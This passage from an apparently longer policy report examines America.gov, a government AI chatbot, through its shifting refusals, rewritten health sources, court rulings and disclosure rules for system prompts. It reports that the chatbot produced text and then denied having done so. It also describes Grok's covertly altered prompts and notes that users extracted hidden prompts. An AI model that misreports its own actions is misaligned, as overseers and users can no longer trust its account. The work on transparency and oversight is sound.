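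Democrats had noticed the earlier answers by then. Senator Adam Schiff of California posted a screenshot of one about Biden's victory and called it "a straight answer from someone in the Trump administration". The publicity gave officials a reason to want different answers, but it isn't evidence that anyone changed them.

### September 30

By Wednesday morning some users were getting refusals again. At about 9:15 a.m. Lotz asked who had won the 2020 election, and the chatbot replied that it did not provide "political commentary, including election results". It gave similar replies about the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021 and about where Barack Obama was born. One of her editors, in New Jersey, also got refusals.

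However, a colleague in northwest Arkansas was told that Biden had won by 306 electoral votes to 232. Another, in Jacksonville, Florida, got different answers depending on whether he asked who had won or who federal sources said had won.

Agence France-Presse (AFP) reported a similar mixture in a story that The Straits Times published as *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). The chatbot refused a question about the 2020 election that it had answered the day before, but it still contradicted Trump on inflation, citing official price data to reject his claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever.

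When Lotz's article came out at 4:47 p.m., she was again getting answers like those from shortly after the launch.

The White House responded that the site would "continue to be updated" to provide the most accurate and reliable information, but it neither confirmed nor denied a change to the instructions. GSA did not immediately answer Lotz's questions about the site's guardrails.

### Possible causes

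Some headlines went beyond the evidence. According to Legum's subheading, the chatbot "was censored", and Tech Times UK's *Trump's New AI Chatbot Challenges His Viral Claims* (2026) described the system in its subheading as "altering its code in real time". Neither reporter had seen the code or the instructions. AFP more carefully called it "unclear" whether the administration had changed the settings, and Lotz wrote that it was impossible to know the cause without details of the configuration.

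On Tuesday the chatbot abruptly started refusing questions on several subjects at about the same time, which a new instruction would explain. Rumman Chowdhury, who founded the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, told Lotz that the guardrails could be aligning the answers with "what the president or his party wants". But the refusals stopped on Tuesday evening, were back on Wednesday morning and had stopped again for Lotz by late afternoon. If instructions alone were responsible, someone must have added and removed them more than once, or applied them to only some users. That is possible on a new site whose staff are still adjusting it.

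David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at the Office of Personnel Management, offered Lotz more innocent explanations. One was that the service had always had a rule against political answers, and that these questions were borderline cases. The model might then apply the rule one time and not the next, "purely probabilistically". This fits the Jacksonville result well, because a small change in wording can change whether the model applies the rule to a borderline question.

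Chance could also explain some of the reversals. Suppose the model refused the grocery question half the time. Legum's sequence of an answer, a refusal and another answer would then occur in one of every eight sets of three tries, so it isn't strong evidence of a change. Chance is a weaker explanation for Tuesday as a whole, because several newsrooms got answers first and refusals later. Even so, reporters had more reason to write about reversals than about consistent answers, and none of them reported asking one question dozens of times, as a statistical test would require.

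Nesting also pointed out that Gemini and Grok may handle the same question differently, which could explain the different replies in New Jersey and Arkansas. A shift in traffic between the models, perhaps because of heavy use on launch day, could also have started the refusals. No one outside the project has shown which model produced which reply.

Stored replies could have repeated a chance refusal to other users for up to two hours, or obscured when a real change happened because some users kept getting the old answer. But a reply stored on Tuesday afternoon would have expired long before Wednesday morning.

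Most plausibly, something about the service changed on Tuesday, and chance, stored replies or the difference between the models made the effect uneven. The change may have been a new instruction, though the published evidence doesn't rule out a shift in traffic.

Even a new instruction would not necessarily be political interference. The midterm elections were five weeks away, and a government website has good reason to stay out of campaigns. Staff might have written a rule against political commentary, found that it blocked plain facts and corrected it the next day. But if officials added the rule to stop the chatbot from contradicting Trump, they suppressed factual answers for a political reason. The return of the original answers is consistent with either a corrected mistake or a retreat after bad publicity.

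The chatbot's own account would not be reliable evidence of the cause. In *The US government's new AI chatbot gives Minecraft's end poem a bureaucratic twist*, Dent (2026) reported that the chatbot wrote a version of the poem that closes the video game Minecraft and then denied doing so.

### The records that would settle it

GSA, the National Design Studio and the two vendors could probably establish the cause from a few technical records, if they kept them:

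| Possible cause | Record needed |
|---|---|
| New instruction or filter | Every version of the system prompt and filter settings, with the time of each change and the name of whoever made it |
| Borderline rule applied by chance | Proof that the settings stayed the same, plus the refusal rate among everyone who asked |
| Two models | A log of which model answered each question |
| Stored replies | The time at which the service created each stored reply and the times at which it reused it |

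These would show what changed, and the messages of whoever requested or approved the change could show why.

Privacy is a reasonable objection to keeping every conversation, since people may ask the site about their health or their debts. But the history of the settings need not contain anything about users, and a count of refusals by subject and hour would not identify anyone.

Congress has asked for AI records, but mainly about Trump's use of AI to inform military operations. In late October 2026 the senior Democrats on two House committees requested a closed-door briefing on that use. According to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (2026), they asked about vendor contracts and policies on keeping AI-related documents. Dille (2026), in *Trump’s AI chatbot conversations may have to be preserved as presidential records*, describes the request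 as one for records of the president's own AI use. The request might not produce America.gov's instructions, which apparently were still unpublished in early December. Committees under the new Democratic majorities could subpoena them from January 2027.

### A presidential order in the chatbot's wording

A test in October gave stronger evidence that a presidential order had affected the chatbot's answers, though only their vocabulary. On the day of the launch, Trump signed an order telling agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". A week later, Schrader (2026), in *Trump’s A.I. chatbot rewrites arts agencies’ words*, put about 40 questions to America.gov and saved a screenshot of each answer.

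A National Endowment for the Arts page encouraged projects that teach "artificial intelligence (AI) competency". The chatbot's summary changed the phrase to "Super Intelligence (SI) competency". When Schrader asked for the exact text, the chatbot quoted the page correctly and cited the president's order as the reason for its own wording. It made the same substitution when summarizing a copyright rule.

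The chatbot was more likely following a standing instruction than drawing on a copy of the order in its source collection, because a question about arts grants would not normally lead a search to an order about terminology. The service did not follow all of Trump's preferred names, at least at launch. It told AP that the Pentagon was the headquarters of the Department of Defense, although Trump had ordered a change to "Department of War" the year before.

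Using a different name does not alter a finding, and the chatbot's account of the copyright rule was otherwise accurate. It also rejected three false premises that Schrader had put in his questions. Still, the test shows that the service can replace an agency's words while citing the agency's page, and a user would have to open that page to notice the change.

Schrader also asked the chatbot which artworks the Smithsonian had removed or altered because of political pressure. It replied that it could not verify an official list, and that allegations in other sources were not a Smithsonian finding. That may be correct, but an institution that gives in to pressure is unlikely to publish such a list. A service restricted to government pages will tend to miss whatever the government has not admitted.

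### When the source page is wrong

An official can also change an answer without changing the model, by editing a page that America.gov cites. This matters most for health questions, because the site's health answers cite agencies run by Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., including the CDC.

Céline Gounder, an infectious disease specialist, asked the chatbot 37 questions on autism, vaccines and other subjects for CBS News. In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, she reported on September 30 that the chatbot got some things right and others wrong. The day before, Kennedy had told a summit that AI could give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". A chatbot that relies on his department's pages can't give an independent second opinion on what his department has written.

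Take CDC's page on vaccines and autism, which Kennedy had ordered rewritten in November 2025. A wrong answer could reach a parent in three steps:

1. The parent asks America.gov whether vaccines cause autism.
2. The service searches its official sources and retrieves the CDC page, which rejects the statement "vaccines do not cause autism" as not evidence-based.
3. The model summarizes the page accurately and links to it.

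The parent gets a misleading answer even though nobody has changed the model, its instructions or its filters. The link makes the answer look more trustworthy, and anyone who follows it will find the same information on the page. The vendor could argue that its model met the truth-seeking principle because it reported the official source correctly.

Such an answer could persuade many people. KFF's *A CDC Website Change May Contribute to the Public’s Uncertainty* (2025) reports that 63 percent of adults had heard the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine has been proven to cause autism. Most people were unsure about this myth rather than firmly convinced of it.

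An altered page does not always determine the answer, because the search may retrieve a different page or the model may rely on its training. America.gov told AP that human emissions were largely responsible for recent warming, citing federal climate science pages, although EPA had removed that explanation from its own page nine months earlier. America.gov also relied on CDC material to contradict Trump's claim that the country required 72 childhood shots. CDC's website can therefore supply a correct answer to one vaccine question and a misleading answer to another.

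A tester can trace an error by first comparing the answer with the page it cites. If they differ, the error probably came from the model or its instructions, as with "Super Intelligence". If they agree, the tester can compare the page with an archived copy and with the research. GSA could run a better test by giving the same model the same question and instructions many times with the old version of the page and many times with the new one. Any consistent difference between the two sets of answers would then come from the edit.

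### Plans for 2027

By early 2027, the administration plans to let people complete forms, applications and renewals through America.gov, including enrollment in Medicare, the health insurance program mainly for older people. At the launch, Trump signed an order requiring agencies to help connect their services. Gebbia described the next stage as a move "from answers to actions".

The Office of Personnel Management launched a chatbot in October for questions about the federal workforce and plans to integrate it with America.gov, according to FedScoop's *OPM launches beta AI chatbot for federal workforce data* (2026). Once the two are integrated, an investigator tracing a wrong answer might need records from two agencies and their vendors.

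A mistake would also do users more harm. Someone who gets no answer about the 2020 election can look it up elsewhere, but a wrong answer about a Medicare deadline may cause someone to miss it. If the new version helps decide who is eligible for a benefit, the government's testing rules for high-impact AI would probably apply to it.

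## Does the comparison between agency science and AI answers hold?

Agencies wrote scientific integrity rules to protect findings made by people. Extending those rules to a service like America.gov assumes that a chatbot's factual answer resembles such a finding closely enough to need protection too. The argument for that can be set out in five steps:

1. A government agency speaks with official authority both when it publishes a finding and when its AI model answers a factual question.
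2. Both the finding and the answer rest on expertise that most people cannot easily check.
3. People with a political stake can alter both.
4. When an official statement of fact has these features, the public needs rules against altering it for political reasons and without scientific grounds.
5. The public therefore needs such rules for the factual answers of government AI models.

If anything, the second premise is truer of a model, because a published assessment describes its methods, while a chatbot may give only a number. The first premise fails for models that the government does not use to answer the public, because nobody takes an ordinary chatbot's reply for an official statement. The argument therefore doesn't cover official pressure on private models, which falls mainly under free speech law.

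The conclusion is also modest. It supports having rules for AI answers, but they need not be the same rules.

### A model has no author

The toxicologist who estimated 30 extra cancers has professional duties and a reputation to lose. If an appointee changes her number, she can recognize the change and object. A model has no career or professional duties, and it can't file a complaint when someone adds an instruction.

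Models also make mistakes that nobody intended. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that LLMs can reflect "skewed or mistaken judgments embedded in their training data" in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), part of a lawsuit between Anthropic and the Defense Department. She also described how a commercial version of Anthropic's model Claude refused some of CDC's prompts in 2025. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model suit CDC's work, and nothing in the court record suggests that CDC suspected malice or negligence. But an outsider who knew only that a vendor had changed what its model would tell a health agency could not have known whether the change was a repair or a response to political pressure.

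However, the definition of political interference depends on who changed a fact and on what grounds, and people write a model's instructions. Suppose the chatbot wrongly gives 45 for a second solvent, whose published estimate is 12. A staff member adds an instruction to give 12, and an appointee adds one to give 3 for the first solvent. Each is a single line in the system prompt, but anyone who has the two published assessments and knows who added each line and why can tell the correction from the distortion. If nobody recorded the changes, the objection is much harder to answer.

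A ban on altering a model's answers would not stop an appointee from leaving a mistaken answer in place because they like it. Rules for AI would therefore also need a duty to correct known errors. Agency reports need correcting too, but unlike a model, they do not produce new errors after publication.

### An agency may limit its service

A government chatbot may decline a question only because it is outside the subject the chatbot covers, just as tax advice is outside the National Weather Service's. This could explain why America.gov declined to tell some users who won the 2020 election.

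That defense is more convincing if the agency announced the limit in advance and applies it evenly. If a service says before launch that it won't give election results, and then refuses to say who won in 2016, 2020 or 2024, users know to look elsewhere. The limit looks much more like suppression if the agency adds it only after an embarrassing answer, or blocks the 2020 result but not the 2024 one.

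An official could get around both tests by writing a broad rule for a narrow purpose. To suppress the estimate of 30, an agency could announce that its chatbot will not discuss any workplace cancer risk. The rule would be public and cover every solvent. The agency should therefore also have to explain how a limit fits the service's purpose, which would be difficult if that purpose is to protect workers.

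### Someone must decide what is true

Doctors long blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid, until researchers in the 1980s showed that a bacterium causes many of them. Before that finding, a rule requiring government models to state the scientific consensus would have made them give the same wrong explanation. It would also have required someone in government to decide what the consensus was.

The best reply is to regulate how answers may change and leave the conclusions to scientists. No one then has to certify that 30 is true. The chatbot gives 30 as the estimate in the agency's assessment, along with the assessment's date and any recorded dissent. If a better study later supports 12, the scientists revise the assessment and the chatbot's answer changes too. An official who thinks 30 is wrong has to persuade the scientists rather than whoever maintains the system prompt.

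The rule fails if officials rewrite the published finding itself, as they did with the CDC's page on vaccines and autism. It also gives little guidance on the many factual questions that no agency has studied.

### Integrity rules can become a means of control

Officials can use the language of integrity against accurate work. Executive Order 14303 invokes scientific rigor while giving political appointees the power to correct findings, and officials could enforce a truthfulness standard for AI in the same way. In the Anthropic case, the government said it could not trust the company "to ensure the integrity of its models". Lin found that the government was actually punishing Anthropic for public criticism, although an appeals court later took a different view of a related penalty.

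This risk depends heavily on how a rule is worded. A rule that says "Answers must be objective" gives power to whoever interprets it, while one that says "Nobody may change a figure without recording their name and evidence" is much harder for an administration to abuse.

How well the rules work also depends on who enforces them. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Goldman, Barbati-Dajches and Reed would give inspectors general a larger role, and they argue that posting complaints publicly would give integrity officials "political cover" to investigate their own leaders. These safeguards could still fail, since a president can dismiss inspectors general. But without rules, officials would have just as much control over the system prompt, and everyone else would have weaker grounds to object.

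### What the First Amendment covers

The First Amendment mainly limits what the government can do to private speakers. It generally does not stop the government from expressing its own views, as the Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024) explains. If a court treated an agency chatbot's answers as the agency's own speech, a worker who got the answer 3 would probably have no free speech claim, even if an appointee had ordered the false number. Protection would have to come from other laws, agency rules or voters.

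According to the Congressional Research Service's *Restrictions on the Speech of Recipients of Federal Funds* (2013), the government has "wide latitude to control the message conveyed with federal dollars" when it pays a private organization, but that latitude does not extend to what the organization says outside the program. Chief Justice Roberts (2013) applied this distinction to grants for fighting HIV abroad in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International, Inc*. Congress had barred recipients from spending the money to promote prostitution, and nobody challenged that condition in the case. It had also required them to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Supreme Court struck down this second condition because an organization cannot profess a belief when it spends federal money and claim to be neutral the rest of the time.

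Roberts drew on earlier cases that are closer to AI. The Court had allowed Congress to require internet filters in libraries that took federal money for internet access, because a library could offer unfiltered access without that money. But it had struck down a ban on editorials by publicly funded broadcasters. The ban applied even to a station that got 1 percent of its budget from the government.

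By analogy, an agency can specify filters and instructions for the chatbot it buys. It would have a weaker legal case for making the developer change the model that everyone else uses, or publicly endorse the number 3. A demand about training, which Executive Order 14319 also covers, is more likely to affect other customers than a demand about a system prompt, because a developer may sell everyone the same trained model. Developers can make separate versions, as Anthropic did with its Claude Gov models for national security users, but that costs money. Roberts conceded that the line is "hardly clear", and a court might give the government more freedom when it buys a product than when it awards a grant.

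A government acting as a regulator has less freedom. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association accused Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, of pressuring insurers to cut ties with it over its support for gun rights. The Supreme Court unanimously held that officials may try to persuade private companies but may not coerce them in order to suppress a view. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* quotes Justice Sonia Sotomayor as writing that an official "cannot do indirectly what she is barred from doing directly".

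A governor may therefore say that a private chatbot's cancer estimate is wrong, but may not pressure the developer to change it by threatening an investigation. The Missouri attorney general's letters about chatbots' rankings of presidents are harder to classify, because he demanded records and mentioned consumer law but did not order a particular answer.

The Court had only assumed that the NRA's allegations were true, as *A Unanimous Court Sides with the NRA in Free Speech Case* (The Regulatory Review, 2024) points out. An appeals court dismissed the suit in 2025, according to the *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* page on Kris Yotam's wiki.

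Developers may also have speech rights in what their models answer, but the law is unsettled. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social media company's choices about which posts to show as expression, and a developer could argue that training a model involves similar choices. But in May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI, to treat a chatbot's output as speech. Even if developers win this argument, it would mostly protect their own services and would not entitle them to decide what an agency's chatbot tells the public.

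### The Anthropic rulings

In 2026 two courts considered whether the government had used its buying power to retaliate against the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic had refused to let the Defense Department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The department then labeled the company a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each label in a different court.

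Lin ruled for the company on August 27. She reviewed Trump's order that all agencies stop using Anthropic's products and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's announcement that defense contractors could not do any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. In its memo justifying the label, the department blamed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Yet Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the department gave the company security clearance and a contract worth up to $200 million.

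Lin distinguished the government's role as a buyer from its role as a regulator. When an agency ends or refuses a contract, courts balance the contractor's right to speak against the agency's needs. Lin held that a government-wide ban and a boycott, meant as an example to other companies, went beyond contracting and were exercises of sovereign power. The government therefore did not get the extra deference a buyer gets, though she found it would have lost either way. She left the government free to choose another vendor.

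In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, voted two to one on September 25 to uphold the department's exclusion of Claude from its own supply chain. Judge Gregory Katsas agreed that the First Amendment protected Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion had harmed the company. But he found that the advocacy had not caused the exclusion, according to the passage in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Anthropic had called for limits on AI since its founding, and the department had kept doing business with it until the company rejected a term permitting "all lawful uses". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the law did not authorize the exclusion, so she did not decide the free speech question.

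The courts disagreed about the government's motive, although they reviewed different actions. Both treated a vendor's public statements as protected, and neither required the department to keep buying from Anthropic.

On the appeals court's reasoning, if a vendor refused a contract term that would let an agency set the solvent answer to 3, the agency could probably drop the vendor without violating the First Amendment. The vendor would have a much better claim if it also told reporters about the dispute and the government then barred government contractors from dealing with it. It would still have to show that the government was punishing the publicity and not the refusal, which is difficult when both happen in the same week.

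The appeals court's decision could make contractors more careful about publicizing disputes, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*. That would matter for factual answers, because the vendor may be the only outsider who knows about an agency's instruction.

To support the finding of a security risk, Katsas also cited restrictions that Anthropic had built into Claude, some of which had blocked government users' requests. A military agency might use the same reasoning against a model trained to refuse to fabricate statistics, but an agency that regulates solvents would find it much harder to invoke national security.

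Both disputes continue. The government said it would appeal Lin's ruling, according to The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the other case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case.

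### Which parts carry over

The comparison holds well enough to justify protecting the factual answers of government AI models, but some scientific integrity rules depend on a human author or a fixed text.

| Part of the integrity rules | Does it transfer? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of political interference | Directly | It depends on who changed a fact and on what grounds |
| Distinction between a finding and a policy | Directly | A model can state the cancer estimate without recommending a ban |
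| Ban on officials altering findings | Directly, for deliberate changes | People write the instructions and choose the sources |
| Correction of errors | Needs redesign | A model can produce new errors at any time, so someone has to keep testing it |
| Comparison of drafts | Needs redesign | Investigators need past settings and many repeated answers |
| A scientist's review before release | Needs redesign | Nobody can read every answer in advance, but scientists can check a sample |
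| Complaints by the author | Needs redesign | Agency staff, vendors or users would have to notice the change and report it |
| The author's professional duties and right to speak to the press | Does not transfer | A model has neither, though the people who run it may |
| Agency rules applied to private chatbots | Does not transfer | Private chatbots do not speak for the government, and the First Amendment limits official control over them |

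## Which disclosure rules could carry over to AI?

A ban on altering a chatbot's factual answers is hard to enforce if nobody outside the agency can see who changed its instructions, known as the system prompt. A few US rules already reveal edits to government documents, and sometimes who made them. None clearly applies to a system prompt, but officials have had decades to find ways around these rules, so anyone drafting one for AI can see which gaps to close.

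### White House edits to regulations

Before an agency publishes a major regulation, reviewers at the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of OMB, read the draft and often ask for changes. Once the regulation is out, Executive Order 12866, which President Bill Clinton signed in 1993, requires the agency to identify every substantive change since it submitted the draft and mark the ones OIRA suggested. The Department of Energy's *Changes recommended by OIRA (June 2012)* (2012) is one such disclosure. OIRA must also release the documents it exchanges with the agency during the review.

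Agencies have often failed to comply. GAO's *Regulatory Reform* examined 122 regulatory actions at four agencies in 1998 and found complete public documentation of the changes for about 26 percent, some documentation for 30 percent and none for 44 percent. The order doesn't require agencies to report that a regulation didn't change, so some of the undocumented regulations may not have changed. GAO's *Rulemaking* (2003) looked at 85 regulations from nine health, safety and environmental agencies. Where the requirements applied, the agencies clearly identified the changes in about 45 percent of cases and clearly identified the changes OIRA had suggested in about 62 percent.

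Officials avoided disclosure mainly through timing. OIRA sometimes read drafts before an agency formally submitted them, and it told GAO that this was when it could have the most influence. But it said the duty to disclose changes covered only the formal review, which could last a single day. It also released documents only if a branch chief or someone more senior had exchanged them, although most exchanges involved lower-ranking reviewers. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration kept the information out of its public file so that it would not enter the official record in a lawsuit.

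GAO recommended extending disclosure to the informal stage, but OMB disagreed. According to POGO, a government watchdog group, OIRA's head, John Graham, argued that neither a statute nor the order required this and cited precedents under freedom of information law. POGO objected that the order plainly refers to "all documents exchanged". OMB had already declined to carry out a similar GAO recommendation from 1998, because OIRA's head at the time thought it was not OMB's role to advise agencies on general administrative practice.

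When agencies did keep records, outsiders could learn what had been changed and who had suggested it, though not necessarily why. GAO established that OIRA had asked EPA to delay listing manganese as a hazardous constituent of waste, and that steel manufacturers and a chemical company had lobbied OIRA against the listing. It could not establish that the lobbying had caused the request, because OIRA might have reached the same view without it.

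The order is still in force, and OIRA was receiving draft regulations under it in August 2026. OMB's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) explains that President Trump extended the order in February 2025 to regulatory agencies that had been independent of White House review. GAO's compliance figures are more than 20 years old, so compliance may now be better or worse.

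### The Clean Air Act's public file

Federal law, rather than a president's order, requires disclosure for most major clean air regulations. Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1977 to require EPA to keep a docket, a public file on each regulation. The docket must include the drafts EPA sent for White House review, the written comments it received and its written responses. For a final regulation, EPA must add these documents by the day it issues the regulation, according to the passage of the law that GAO quotes in a legal opinion.

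This rule is stronger than the executive order because readers get the reviewers' own words instead of an agency's summary. It is also still in force, and only Congress can repeal it.

But the rule covers only what people write down. In *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981), a federal appeals court held that EPA generally did not have to record conversations with White House officials in the docket, including a meeting with President Carter. An official can therefore ask by phone for a number to be changed, and the docket usually won't have to show it. The law also excludes the White House drafts and comments from the record that a court reviews, so they are more useful to reporters and Congress than to anyone suing EPA.

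There is little direct evidence of how well EPA has complied, because GAO's figures measured compliance with the executive order instead. In 2003, GAO praised the documentation of EPA's Office of Water, but not that of the Office of Air and Radiation, which writes the clean air regulations.

### Requests to correct information

The Information Quality Act, passed in 2000, lets people ask an agency to correct information that affects them. Under OMB's guidance, the agency should answer within 120 days and allow an appeal. The agency does not have to reveal who introduced the error or why.

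The agency judges each correction request itself, so it can follow the procedure and still refuse the correction. In 2006 a federal appeals court dismissed the salt industry's challenge to government statements about salt and blood pressure, holding that the law gives nobody an enforceable right to correct information. Guidance issued in 2019 by OMB, the White House budget office, also tells agencies to show it their draft replies. OMB could therefore review the reply to a complaint about an error that the White House had ordered.

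The act remains in force, and HHS used it to justify rewriting CDC's page on vaccines and autism. A pediatrician could use the same law to request a correction to that page, but HHS would decide whether to grant it.

It is less clear that the act covers a chatbot. A service that gives thousands of people much the same answer is better seen as publishing it, but an agency might argue that each reply is correspondence with an individual, which OMB's guidelines exclude.

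### Grok's system prompt

The closest AI precedent comes from a private company, xAI. On May 14, 2025, its chatbot Grok began bringing up alleged violence against white people in South Africa when users of the social network X asked about other things. xAI said in a statement quoted by VentureBeat that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 that morning and circumvented the company's review process. The statement did not name the person or give a motive.

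It was the second such incident in three months. In February, users found an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI also blamed that incident on an unauthorized change.

After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, and to stop employees from changing them without review. It has a mixed record of keeping those promises.

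xAI's published prompts worked roughly as a public record should when Grok posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler" in July 2025. Reporters could check the prompts and see that xAI had recently told Grok not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" and then removed the line, according to a news report reposted on TechYes.

But when xAI explained the incident, it also blamed a different instruction, which praised Grok for being unafraid to offend people. The programmer Simon Willison found that this instruction was missing from the published history. He noted that xAI updated the history by hand, and he suggested automating the updates.

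In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* credited xAI with regularly releasing its prompts. By May 2026, xAI's published collection had gone about six months without an update, according to SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*. Because xAI was still developing the product, it probably kept changing the prompts but stopped publishing the changes.

The lapse affected a government service. Government Executive (2026) reported in February that a federal website built by the National Design Studio was using the public version of Grok. The White House, HHS and the Agriculture Department did not answer the outlet's questions about what guardrails kept the answers accurate. xAI's outdated collection was probably the closest thing to a public record of the site's instructions.

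A company's change log can also be misleading. Grokipedia, xAI's AI-written encyclopedia, lists the edits people suggest to each article and whether the system accepted them. *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026) found that many edits once marked as accepted in the log now appeared as rejected, apparently as a side effect of a mass rewrite in March 2026 rather than a cover-up. On the page about the actress Prunella Scales, nine of ten accepted edits had changed status, although the article seemed to contain them. Researchers could show this only because the Tow Center for Digital Journalism had saved an earlier copy of the log.

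### What developers publish about their models

Other developers vary widely in what they disclose. The Future of Life Institute reported that, as of November 2025, Anthropic published the system prompts for Claude's website and apps and logged changes to them. Those prompts do not apply when another organization, such as a government agency, builds its own service on Claude. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta did not publish the system prompts of their leading models. Google's Gemini is one of the two models behind America.gov.

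Several companies also publish longer documents on how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution both call for accuracy and for balance on disputed political subjects. A European Union code of practice goes further by asking developers that sign it to report the system prompt and the topics their models should refuse. The report goes only to regulators, not the public.

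In its 2025 test of political balance, Anthropic gave models 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political viewpoints and compared the answers. OpenAI used about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded with different political slants. A model could pass either test and still give everyone the same wrong cancer estimate.

Neither company reported results for a model that a government agency had configured. Anthropic's constitution, as published in January 2026, covers its general-access models and acknowledges that some specialized models do not fully fit it. Even a complete account of the developer's intentions would leave out whatever the agency added later.

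### A public change record

An agency could fill this gap by publishing every change to its AI service that might affect factual answers. Suppose our invented agency replaces an instruction about the solvent. The entry might read:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date and time | March 3, 2027, 9:10 a.m. |
| Old text | "If users ask about cancer risk, give the estimate in the agency's assessment and link to it." |
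| New text | "Do not give cancer estimates for workplace chemicals. Refer users to the agency's website." |
| Reason | Users may mistake the risk from a whole career for the risk from one day |
| Evidence for the reason | None attached |
| Requester | The deputy chief of staff, a political appointee |
| Approver | The head of the web team, a career employee |
| Test before, 200 answers | 184 gave 30, 6 gave another number, 10 declined |
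| Test after, 200 answers | 4 gave 30, none gave another number, 196 declined |

A real entry would give both officials' names. The stated reason is plausible, since some users probably misread the estimate. But the agency could have told the model to explain that 30 in 100,000 refers to exposure over a career. Instead, it eliminated 180 correct answers along with six wrong ones. An official could truthfully announce that the chatbot had stopped giving wrong cancer figures, so the record has to include the number of refusals as well as the number of errors.

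A reporter or a congressional committee can see from the entry whom to ask, and that nobody offered evidence at the time. The entry does not prove that the deputy chief of staff wanted to hide the number.

OIRA's informal reviews suggest that the record should cover a request from the moment someone makes it, including by telephone, and should name the requester regardless of rank or office. Otherwise, a White House aide could call the web team and the record would list the team's head as the source. An approver could still falsify the requester's name, but would then be signing a false record.

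xAI's experience is a reason to have the software that installs a new prompt publish the entry automatically. This would matter for a service like America.gov, where refusals came and went within a day and a weekly summary might have missed them. Nobody should be able to edit an old entry, only add a correction beneath it, and an outside library should hold copies.

The record should also cover filters, the choice of model and any source that someone adds, removes or blocks. Logging every edit to America.gov's roughly 29,000 sources would make the important changes hard to find, so the service could instead save each version of a page it searches. When a vendor updates its model, the agency may not know what changed, but it can record the date and repeat the tests.

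Published instructions would help users interpret strange refusals. Schrader asked America.gov whether Trump had ever been sued over art, and it declined on the ground that he was "a private individual". The model may have misapplied a sensible rule about private people, or someone may have written a special rule about the president. Readers could probably tell which had happened if they could see the instructions.

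OMB has an early opportunity to require such a record. The order Trump signed at America.gov's launch gave OMB 90 days, until late December 2026, to tell agencies how to connect their services to the site, according to *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* (Stan, 2026).

### Objections to publishing instructions

Some instructions should stay secret for security reasons. Once people can apply for benefits through America.gov, for example, the service may need hidden rules for spotting fraud. The agency could black out those lines and publish a hash of the whole prompt, a short code calculated from the text that changes if even one letter does. If Congress later obtained the full prompt, anyone with access to it could recalculate the hash to confirm that the agency had used that version. Instructions about what the model states as fact would rarely qualify for secrecy.

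A vendor may have a fair claim to protect its own prompt as a trade secret, but that claim doesn't cover an agency's additions, which GSA's draft clauses classified as government data. The SBA Office of Advocacy already publishes its own prompts for analyzing federal texts in *From the Desk of the Chief Counsel* and invites other agencies to adapt them. Those prompts are an easier case because they are tools for staff rather than part of a public chatbot. If a vendor refused to disclose its prompt, the record would be incomplete, but the before-and-after tests would still show the prompt's effects.

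**Manipulation.** People who know a chatbot's instructions can more easily word a question to get around them. This is a serious problem if the chatbot can approve payments. Manipulating factual answers gains people less, because someone who tricks the chatbot into giving a false answer has mostly misled themselves, although they could post a screenshot of it. Secrecy is also weak protection, since users can often get a model to reveal its instructions, as they did with Grok in February 2025.

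**Deliberations.** The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) gives the public a right to request agency records, but exempts internal discussions that come before a decision so that staff can give frank advice. An email in which staff debate whether an agency's chatbot should give cancer estimates would probably be exempt.

An instruction in use reflects a decision the agency has already made. In *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975), the Supreme Court held that the Freedom of Information Act exemption for advice leading up to a decision does not protect the rules an agency actually applies. No court appears to have applied this to a system prompt, but the argument for doing so is a good one.

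The requester's name is harder to disclose because a request comes before the decision. But the exemption only permits agencies to withhold such information, so OMB or Congress could still require them to disclose the name. OIRA warned GAO that disclosing informal edits might have a "chilling effect" on its discussions with agencies, but GAO saw no sign of this where agencies were already disclosing them.

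FOIA on its own would be a poor substitute for a change record. Replies can take months or years, and the law does not cover White House offices that only advise the president. The National Design Studio does more than advise, since it builds websites, but it might still claim to be exempt.

### What outside archives can record

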